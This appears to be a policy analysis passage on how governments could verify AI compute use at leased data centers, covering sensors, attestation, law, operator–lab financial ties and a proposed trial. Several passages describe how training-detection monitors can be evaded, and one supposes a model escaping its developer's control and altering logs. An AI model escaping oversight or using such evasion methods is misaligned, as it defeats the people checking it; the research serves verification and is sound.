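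Companies can also stage an inspection. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the group set out dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of machines it had already shipped, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. So inspectors have to check that the machines run and verify their guides' identities. Live video is cheaper than a visit, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that AI can now fake a camera feed in real time, and suggests that inspectors give staff unpredictable instructions during the call.

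Counting chips helps detect smuggling, which is not the main worry at a famous lab's American campus. An inspector at Colossus 1 would have counted the same chips the day before Anthropic took over the site and the day after, so the count would not have revealed the takeover.

Logs and bills come closer to showing how the chips are used. The same paper proposes twice-yearly FLOP reports, submitted with billing and usage records so that an auditor could check the totals. Nobody yet does this for export control. Checking bills this way would work less well at a single-tenant campus, where the tenant often pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. If Anthropic's invoices matched its contract, an auditor would have confirmed what it paid but not how much it used the chips. The operator's records of chip activity would be more useful, if it has them. But if the lab runs its own scheduling software,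 the lab holds the records of who submitted which job and the list of people who can log in, so an auditor looking for a sub-tenant would have to ask the lab for both.

### Why the operator often can't show the work

If an inspector in a New Mexico data hall asked Oracle what the machines were doing, Oracle might not be able to say. Its contract probably restricts it from looking at its customer's code and data, and showing them to an official without a legal order could breach that contract. Oracle may also have no practical way to look. A lab that rents whole machines can install its own operating system and keep the administrator passwords, so the operator's staff would only replace broken parts and keep the power and cooling running.

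Confidential computing, a hardware feature of recent chips, would block the operator's remaining access to a customer's data, though the operator could still switch the machine off. The chip sets aside a protected area that the operator's software can't read, and encrypts data on its way in and out. Before the customer sends anything sensitive, the chip uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a step known as attestation. The customer checks the signature and only then releases the keys that decrypt its model.

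The same feature could help an inspector, because attestation is evidence of which program ran. Heim and colleagues thought that, with more research, confidential computing might let customers prove what training data they used, or that they ran a particular safety test, while keeping everything else secret. But an attestation covers only the chips and programs that the lab chooses to present, so it can't show that nothing else is running elsewhere in the data center.

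### What researchers have tested

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish checking that declared work is what the lab says it is from checking that there is no undeclared work. They outline six approaches: security features in chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They concede that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". Interviews and whistleblower programs need no new technology and could start soonest.

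Some experimental evidence now supports the sensors. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software learned the patterns of the declared work, in this case running a model for users (inference) and sitting idle, and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training that Kimpson hid among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

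The method needs both companies to cooperate at a campus like the one in New Mexico. The operator would have to let someone fit the probes, and the tenant would have to run samples of its declared work for the software to learn from. The tenant could cheat at that stage. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm level could stop the monitor from detecting training run alongside inference. The monitor still detected ordinary training, so a test using it would not have exposed the fault.

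Kimpson's experiment also used a small model, with 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size, and did not test an operator who adapts its evasion methods to the detector. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, probes on 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. A verifier could probably ignore most of them, since a large training run should trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once, but nobody has tried this on a cluster.

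A power meter on the whole site would be much less intrusive. Training tends to alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second, so a site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm that inference lacks. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a detector for that rhythm caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute samples, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of the samples, but over a full day the detector caught at least 87 percent of such runs. The disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute for the same result in small-scale trials.

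All the power data in that study came from a simulation. The simulation gave one main job 90 percent of the AI computing power, so it provides little evidence about a training run that uses a quarter of a campus. It also assumed that the equipment between the chips and the meter passes on the rhythmic swings in power use. Grid operators dislike these swings, and a site that installed batteries to smooth them might unintentionally hide the signal.

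Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording what goes in and out of the building. Devices on every outside connection would compute a fingerprint of the traffic and send only the fingerprints to the verifier, while the lab kept the traffic. The verifier would later pick fingerprints at random, and the lab would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where software could check it without showing it to anyone. If the lab had misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks would catch it about 96 percent of the time. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it, and they expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret job out of the building unnoticed,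 but it would not stop the job from running.

| Method | Evidence so far | Whose help it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips on site | In use for export control | Operator |
| Current sensors on chips | Kimpson's test on one chip | Operator and tenant |
| Power meter for the site | Simulation by Kimpson and colleagues | Operator |
| Fingerprints of outside traffic | Design by Cankaya and colleagues, not built | Operator and tenant |
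| Rerunning declared jobs | In three of Koopmanschap and Barten's eight proposals; exact repetition is still difficult | Tenant |
| Attestation by the chip | Available in recent chips, but not for proving everything a site does | Tenant |

The UN Secretary-General's independent Scientific Advisory Board reached a similar view in its June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*. It judged that outsiders could verify some things now or soon, including the amount of compute, how it is divided between training and inference, and whether a lab followed its safety-testing procedures. The board thought confidential computing could already support some checks, though it would probably not hold up against every state's spies. Expert estimates for building checks into the hardware ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". For the most sensitive checks, the board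 suggested neutral data centers that the parties would build and guard together.

Most of this research is about how rival governments could verify a rule against large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that researchers focus on training runs as a proxy because nobody understands the dangers well enough to ban dangerous development directly. The proxy doesn't work at OpenAI's campuses, because OpenAI may legally train there. A training detector would help mainly at a site that a lab had declared inference-only. Elsewhere, an official would more likely want to know which model the lab was training and whether anyone had tested it.

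Only the lab can answer that, by giving testers access to the model. Testers can usually work from their own offices, over the same kind of connection customers use, and don't need to know which building the model runs in. They can find out what the model does in their tests, but not whether the lab has a stronger one in reserve. Without some form of attestation, they also have to trust the lab that the model they tested is the one it will release.

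### What the law allows

The European Commission has the clearest powers, and they concern models. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets it demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, as the European Commission's *Article 91* page explains. In the act a "provider" is the company that develops a model, so the duty falls on OpenAI and not on Oracle. Under Article 92 the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can request access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including to source code. Both powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

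A draft of the procedural rules went further and would have let the Commission inspect model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The Commission has since adopted its procedure as Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, whose first recital, published on EUR-Lex, mentions interfaces, other technical tools and source code. Even a power to inspect hosting infrastructure would be awkward to use in New Mexico, because Oracle owns the machines and they are outside the EU.

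No US federal or state law appears to create a right to enter a data center for AI oversight. State laws on frontier AI, such as the one California passed in 2025, mainly require labs to publish and report information. Fire and workplace-safety inspectors can visit, but not to check what the chips compute.

The Defense Production Act, the basis for the reports required in 2023, may come closest to authorizing inspections, because it also mentions inspecting "premises or property" where needed to administer the act. No president appears to have used it to send inspectors to a lab's data center, and doing so would probably be challenged in court.

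US export officials already have a way to inspect sites abroad. Companies in their validated end-user program can receive controlled technology without a separate license for each shipment. In return, they must agree "to allow on-site reviews by U.S. Government officials", according to the June 2026 regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website for importers. BIS has extended the program to data centers. The reviews check whether a site follows export rules, not whether AI is developed safely, but they show that companies will accept visits in exchange for something they want.

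The US Constitution would limit any new inspection law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses them entry, with an exception for closely regulated trades such as gun dealing. In 2015 it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because the hotels had no chance to object first. In 1964 it held that a hotel clerk can't consent to a search of a guest's room. By analogy, Oracle could choose to hand over its own records on OpenAI, but it probably couldn't consent to a search of OpenAI's machines.

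### The Paris Call

In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies made a voluntary promise that developers will "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The promise applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the support should be "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A lab that already lets a few outside testers see its models before release could fairly claim to be complying without doing anything new.

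The promise covers only models. The declaration doesn't mention data centers, and it contains no specific commitments for the companies that run them. Microsoft, a large compute provider as well as a developer, signed, but Oracle and SB Energy are not on the list. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak to be effective.

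The published copies also differ on whether they list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results. The word appears in the French copy, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and in the Dutch copy, but not in the Canadian copy, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Canada may have posted an earlier draft.

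### Theft, leaks and too few inspectors

Labs have good reason to fear that an inspector might steal a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The risk depends on the kind of access. An inspector who reads serial numbers off racks doesn't need to use the lab's computers, but one who examines a running job might need the same passwords a thief would want. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting visits to randomly chosen chips or racks, to check whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. Cankaya and colleagues' design goes further, giving the verifier only fingerprints and letting the lab watch everything that is sent.

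Leaks of lesser secrets are harder to prevent. An inspector who has walked through a campus knows roughly how the lab connects its chips, and could take that knowledge to a job with a competitor. Governments could impose a waiting period before such moves, but that would make inspection work even less attractive, and it already pays far less than the labs do.

The shortage of inspectors affects some checks more than others. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the US export-control bureau is already stretched and that no system exists for accrediting outside auditors who could help. Counting chips at known campuses would not take many people. Visiting 30 campuses twice a year, with a team of four spending a week on each visit, would take 240 person-weeks, or about five full-time staff, plus the time to write reports. Checking the work the chips are doing would take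 people who understand large training runs, and most of them work for the companies under inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but it cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, which include short-notice visits and monitoring for active deception, are not yet feasible.

A good set of remote tests seems enough to learn what a model can do, and visiting the racks would add almost nothing. A government might therefore skip inspections if it decides that remote evaluation is cheaper. But remote testers depend on the lab to tell them which models exist. A lab could offer a good model for testing and train a better one in another hall, or at a site where nobody has a right to look. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, had a similar problem.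 It relied heavily on visits to known facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons program until the early 1990s.

### Getting through the door

Customer verification can still help an inspector get in. An inspector who knows only that OpenAI is the tenant also needs the legal name of the company that controls the machines, and someone there with the authority to open a rack or approve a test, even on a weekend. At the Ohio campus, that may mean one contact at SB Energy for the building and another at OpenAI for the chips. A verified list of names would also have made it harder to pass off a stranger as a law firm's assistant, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case.

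The check also happens before the customer has the chips, so an operator that has to collect documents from its customer could collect consent to inspection at the same time. The lease could require the tenant to accept visits by named officials or experts, allow sensors, run sample work for the visitors, and put the same terms in any sublease. Without the sublease term, a sub-tenant could object that it never agreed to an inspection, and the operator might not know whom to ask. The validated end-user program gets its right of entry similarly, by getting agreement before the technology arrives.

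OpenAI has already signed its lease in Ohio. If that lease has no inspection terms, officials would need a law that overrides it or both companies' consent to change it. If a government required that consent as a condition of doing business, the requirement might also be challenged in court, though a signed clause is easier to defend than a surprise visit. Someone would also have to update the contact's name each time that person changed jobs, which could be often at an AI lab.

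## Whether the operator can say anything the lab cannot

Most of the useful checks on a known tenant ultimately require asking the lab. Only OpenAI can say for certain which jobs at its New Mexico campus are training runs, or whether a partner is using some of the chips. A legislature could therefore exempt operators and put every duty on the lab.

Putting the reporting duty on the lab would have advantages. A lab can report on all its sites, while each operator sees only its own. Anthropic, for example, has announced deals for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, five more from Google and Broadcom, and chips at both of SpaceX's clusters in Memphis. The lab also decides what to train and when to release it, so a fine on the lab would penalize the people who take the risk. The duty would still apply if the lab moved to another data center, as Anthropic did when it took over Colossus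 1.

### What labs already have to disclose

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to regulate labs.

| Law | In force | What the lab has to disclose | Compute figures? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Safety framework, transparency reports, serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | No |
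| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk assessments and serious incidents | Yes, for training each model |

SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A lab therefore has to know its compute to know whether the law applies, but it doesn't have to file the number. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (California Legislature, 2025). According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), labs must also share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the law extends whistleblower protections. A protected employee could be a better second source than an operator, since an engineer at the lab knows what a training run is for, but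 only if someone is willing to come forward.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The amended act appears to require the largest labs to file a statement of who owns them. If so, New York will get part of the due diligence file directly from the lab, and an operator that collected the same ownership information would add little except a chance to spot discrepancies between the two.

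Of the three laws, only the EU act requires developers to document the computing resources and time they used to train a model, and to give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10^25 FLOP. The New Mexico campus could do that much computing in under two hours, so the notice would reveal little about OpenAI beyond the existence of a new model.

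The documented compute figure is more useful. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate it from their chip use, with an error of up to 30 percent. An operator could confirm the chips and hours from its billing records, but only the lab has a duty to report.

The main federal proposals of 2026 also concentrate on labs. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), it sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, applies a $500 million revenue test, and would let courts halt a model for 45 days. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*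 (Hashim, 2026) calls it much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

Anthropic's draft provides for independent evaluators, rather than the operator, as a second source. They would register with the Commerce Department, test labs' models, and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The labs could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Press accounts of these bills mention no duty for companies that run data centers.

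### Four roles for an operator

Heim and colleagues would keep rules on labs, but they argue that a government which relies on labs' own reports will have trouble spotting violations, because labs have growing incentives to obscure what they are doing. They propose that compute providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. They compare providers to airlines, which have to check passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding.

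Part of their argument is about efficiency. One provider typically serves several AI companies, so a regulator could deal with a handful of providers instead of searching for labs. That doesn't apply at a single-tenant campus, so the four roles need some other justification there.

As a securer, the operator guards the building, restricts access to the machines and keeps the chips' built-in software up to date. This is the only role in which it is likely to know things the lab doesn't. If one of Oracle's technicians walked out of a data hall with a drive, Oracle might find out first, and OpenAI couldn't report the theft until Oracle told it. Heim and colleagues judge that providers' ordinary security is probably enough to stop opportunistic thieves but not well-funded experts. Requiring operators to report break-ins would therefore be worthwhile even when the tenant is the most famous lab.

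Record keeping mostly means keeping data the operator already collects for billing. The lab has the same information in more detail, at least until something goes wrong. Heim and colleagues want operators to keep records partly so that investigators can reconstruct an incident if the developer's records are poor. A model that got out of its developer's control might also be able to alter the lab's logs, and the operator's meters would probably be harder for it to reach. Nobody needs to read the operator's records in normal times, so this role adds little work and does not depend on officials having time to look.

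As a verifier, the operator would check a lab's statements against its own measurements and refer inconsistencies to the government. Heim and colleagues also suggest a simpler check, in which the operator, before providing computing power for a large training run, asks for proof that the lab has notified the government of it. That works when a customer orders a new cluster for a particular run. At a campus like the one in New Mexico, OpenAI will already have the chips and can start a run without asking Oracle. The operator could ask for proof only when it hands over a new building or new machines.

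Enforcement means limiting or cutting off a customer's access to computing power. Heim and colleagues rate this highly feasible for a whole customer account, but not for a single model, since the operator can't see which model is running. They also list gentler steps, such as slowing access or reducing the number of machines. At a single-tenant campus the account covers the entire site, so a full cut-off might stop both a dangerous training run and a service that millions of people use. It might also fail to stop the run, because a lab with several operators could move the work.

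The operator can act on a violation it didn't discover. Heim and colleagues separate verification from enforcement because an order could rest on information from law enforcement or other sources. If a court ordered a lab to halt a model, the operator would be needed only if the lab refused or had lost control of the model. The operator could then shut off the computers running it.

### Comparing the two accounts

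Officials can compare the operator's account with the lab's only if both exist, and public filings about Anthropic's deal with SpaceX suggest what the comparison might show. SpaceX's filing in May 2026 described payments until May 2029. Elon Musk, its chief executive, then described the deal as a six-month lease, a term the filing hadn't mentioned, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. In October, Anthropic's filing gave a much higher rent and ruled out any notice before January 2027.

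The two companies had changed the terms between the filings, so neither filing was necessarily wrong. But Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, points out that only Anthropic had filed the new terms. An official who read only SpaceX's filings would have had out-of-date information about the site's largest tenant, and would have needed the lab's filing to correct it. This example concerns rent, which investors care about, and neither company files anything comparable about the jobs run on the machines.

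Comparing the lab's compute total with the operator's could miss many large training runs. By the earlier estimate, the New Mexico campus will perform about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP every six months. The EU allows a 30 percent error in estimates of training compute. If the same tolerance applied here, each total could be off by about 7 × 10^27 FLOP without anyone lying. That is equivalent to about 70 training runs at the old US reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

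Chip-hours are better to compare, since the operator bills for them and the lab's scheduling software can count them. If OpenAI declared that its largest job used 300,000 chips for ten days, and Oracle's network records showed 2 million chips exchanging data throughout, measurement error could not explain the difference. So the operator's account is most useful for large, simple facts that are hard for a lab to misstate, such as how many chips worked together and when they started.

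### Money between operators and labs

An operator's account adds less to the lab's account if the operator has reasons to agree with the lab. The companies that supply compute to OpenAI and Anthropic have unusually strong reasons to do so.

| Operator and lab | Ownership | Contract | Weight in the operator's business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, OpenAI | Microsoft held about 27% in October 2025 | $250 billion of cloud services, agreed in October 2025 | About 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion commercial order backlog in January 2026 |
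| Oracle, OpenAI | Both were initial funders of Stargate | Reportedly $300 billion over about five years | $60 billion a year, slightly more than Oracle's whole revenue in the year to May 2025 |
| SB Energy, OpenAI | SoftBank, its parent, said in February 2026 that it would hold about 13% of OpenAI | 20-year lease in Ohio | Not public |
| Amazon, Anthropic | 14.6%, non-voting | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | About 1.5% of Amazon's 2025 revenue each year |
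| Google, Anthropic | 13.4%, non-voting | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | About 4% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue each year |
| SpaceX, Anthropic | SpaceX owns a competing lab, xAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 34.5% of revenue in one quarter of 2026 |

The SpaceX contract figure comes from IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that SpaceX now gets more than half its revenue from renting compute to Anthropic and Google. Going by these figures, SpaceX has the most to lose if Anthropic takes offence and leaves.

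Amazon, by contrast, would hardly notice the loss of Anthropic's rent, but its shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion at the listing price, according to Lichtenberg. That is nearly 15 years of the minimum payments. If a report from Amazon led to a scandal and Anthropic's shares fell by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on paper. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of such shares as mainly "strategic business partners". This keeps Amazon from controlling Anthropic, but Amazon still has a financial interest in what happens to the company.

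OpenAI also owns part of its landlord in Ohio, SB Energy, after investing $500 million in January 2026. Suppliers lend to labs as well. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of notes through which Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, covers Anthropic's chip rent. The interest accumulates instead of falling due in cash. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If one of these companies cut off a lab, it could hurt the others, which would presumably all object.

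Labs and operators depend on each other, which gives operators some power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud providers, at least $389.9 billion of it to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX's AI unit and Microsoft. Anthropic can't easily replace any of these four because demand for its models is so high. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, notes that the SpaceX agreements could end before the longer-term capacity meant to replace them arrives.

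Auditing rules offer a standard for independence, because clients pay auditors just as they pay operators. US rules bar an accounting firm from holding any direct investment in a company it audits. The international ethics code for accountants requires an outside review if one listed client supplies more than 15 percent of a firm's fees for two years running, and generally requires the firm to step down after five years. Microsoft, Amazon and Google would fail the investment test, and SpaceX's dependence on Anthropic is more than twice the 15 percent limit.

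An operator can report a count of chips, though, which is harder to slant than an auditor's opinion on whether accounts are fair. The operator's bill to the lab also appears in both companies' books, which their auditors check. For a false count to match those books, staff at both companies would have to agree on it and keep agreeing, with penalties for both. Financial ties are therefore a bigger problem for duties that require the operator's judgment than for counting chips.

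That is a reason to doubt Heim and colleagues' suggestion that providers might report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Under that rule, Amazon would have to decide that its own investment looked suspicious, and Anthropic would know who had reported it. If every operator had to file the same figures every month, Amazon would not have to make that judgment, and Anthropic would have no reason to resent the report.

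### Whether an operator would act against its tenant

When SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Musk wrote that the company reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the formal announcement contained no such clause. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and saw the claim as a new supply risk for Anthropic.

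Musk also gave a more ordinary reason for wanting the machines back. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that he promised Anthropic a reasonable way out but warned that SpaceX might need the capacity if compute became very scarce. An operator that also runs a competing lab could easily describe a commercial decision as a safety measure. A law that let operators cut off labs on safety grounds would need to require approval from a regulator or court, except perhaps for a few hours in an emergency.

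Cloud companies have cut off well-known customers before. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, because of posts that encouraged violence. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its business records without opening the customer's files, found evidence for parts of the report, and the next month disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

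The Microsoft case is probably the best evidence that an operator can add something when everyone knows who the customer is. Microsoft's records of how much storage the customer used, and where, helped to settle a dispute about what the customer was doing. But Microsoft looked only after a newspaper investigation. Neither Parler nor the Israeli unit can have mattered much to its operator's income, and neither operator owned a stake in its customer. Microsoft would face a much harder decision about OpenAI, a major customer that it partly owns.

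Nvidia's backing for the Ohio lease may not make SB Energy more willing to act against OpenAI. Deutscher describes the backing as protection against OpenAI walking away, so it may not apply if SB Energy shuts OpenAI out. Even if it did, Nvidia, which was also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy, would probably not want to pay.

Operators routinely report customers when the law requires it. Heim and colleagues point out that cloud companies already have to report child sexual abuse material, whoever the customer is. A similar duty for AI would have to name events that an operator can recognize, such as a break-in, an undeclared company on the network or a job far larger than the lab had declared. If the duty were to report "dangerous" work, the operator would have to guess, because it can't see whether the work is dangerous.

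### Labs that own their data centers

An operator cannot provide a second account when it is the same company as the lab. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, run their own data centers, and Forlini reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own. A law that relied on outside operators would give officials a check on OpenAI and Anthropic but not on several of their largest competitors.

In 2023, Egan and Heim suggested that such companies might keep the same records on their own use of compute, and called for more research on the idea. The following year, Heim and colleagues argued more firmly that a company shouldn't be able to escape the rules by calling its use internal or by failing to identify itself as a customer.

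Including operators that run their own AI labs would close a loophole and give officials a record to inspect, but it would not give them an independent source. Google's cloud division would be reporting on Google's researchers, and both answer to the same chief executive. The operator's duty at such a company is in effect another duty on the lab, and a legislature might as well write it that way.

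When a lab runs its own data center, officials could get some information from other companies. Nvidia knows how many chips it sold to Meta, and the local power company knows roughly how much electricity a site draws from the grid. Google is harder to check this way because it designs its own chips, although Broadcom and the factories that make them have records of what they shipped. None of these companies would know about a particular training run. Officials would have to rely mostly on inspectors and protected whistleblowers for information that an operator might report at other sites.

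Colossus 2 combines the two problems. Anthropic has said that its deal with SpaceX includes chips there, so SpaceX may run its own lab's work and a competitor's at the same site. SpaceX would have a strong incentive to report Anthropic's unusually large jobs promptly and a weaker one to report its own. Anthropic would be well placed to notice if SpaceX took machines away from it for a large run.

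Unfairness is a better objection to an uneven rule than the risk that it pushes labs to build instead of rent. OpenAI could reasonably ask why its landlord has to file reports about it when Google, which has no landlord, faces no such reports. A lab seems unlikely to spend tens of billions of dollars on a campus to avoid a monthly form.

### A trial that would help

Much of this disagreement is about facts that a fairly inexpensive trial could establish. One lab and one operator would each file a monthly report on the same site for six months, without seeing the other's, and a neutral referee would compare them. Both reports would give the number of chips running, the chip-hours, the largest job and its start date, the split between training and inference, and any other company with access.

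The referee would also need some errors to look for, since honest reports might agree because nothing had gone wrong. The lab could plant 20 false statements known only to it and the referee, such as a training job reported as inference or a contractor left off the list. If the operator's report exposed none of the 20, its chance of exposing any one such statement would probably be below 14 percent (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), and the case for duties on the lab alone would be much stronger. If it exposed most of the false chip counts but none of the false descriptions of the work, a legislature would know which questions to ask each company.

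The trial would be better with two sites, one where the operator runs the computers and one where it supplies only the building and power. The results would show whether a duty on the second kind of operator is worth imposing.

A trial couldn't test whether an operator would report independently of its tenant, because an operator that knows it is being checked has no reason to protect the tenant. Old records might be a better test. The EU can already request the training compute that labs document for their models, and operators have bills from the months of training, which nobody prepared for such a comparison. The Commission could ask a lab to let its operators release those bills for one finished model. If the chip-hours billed were far below or far above what the documented compute required, officials would have learned something from the operator that the lab had not told them.
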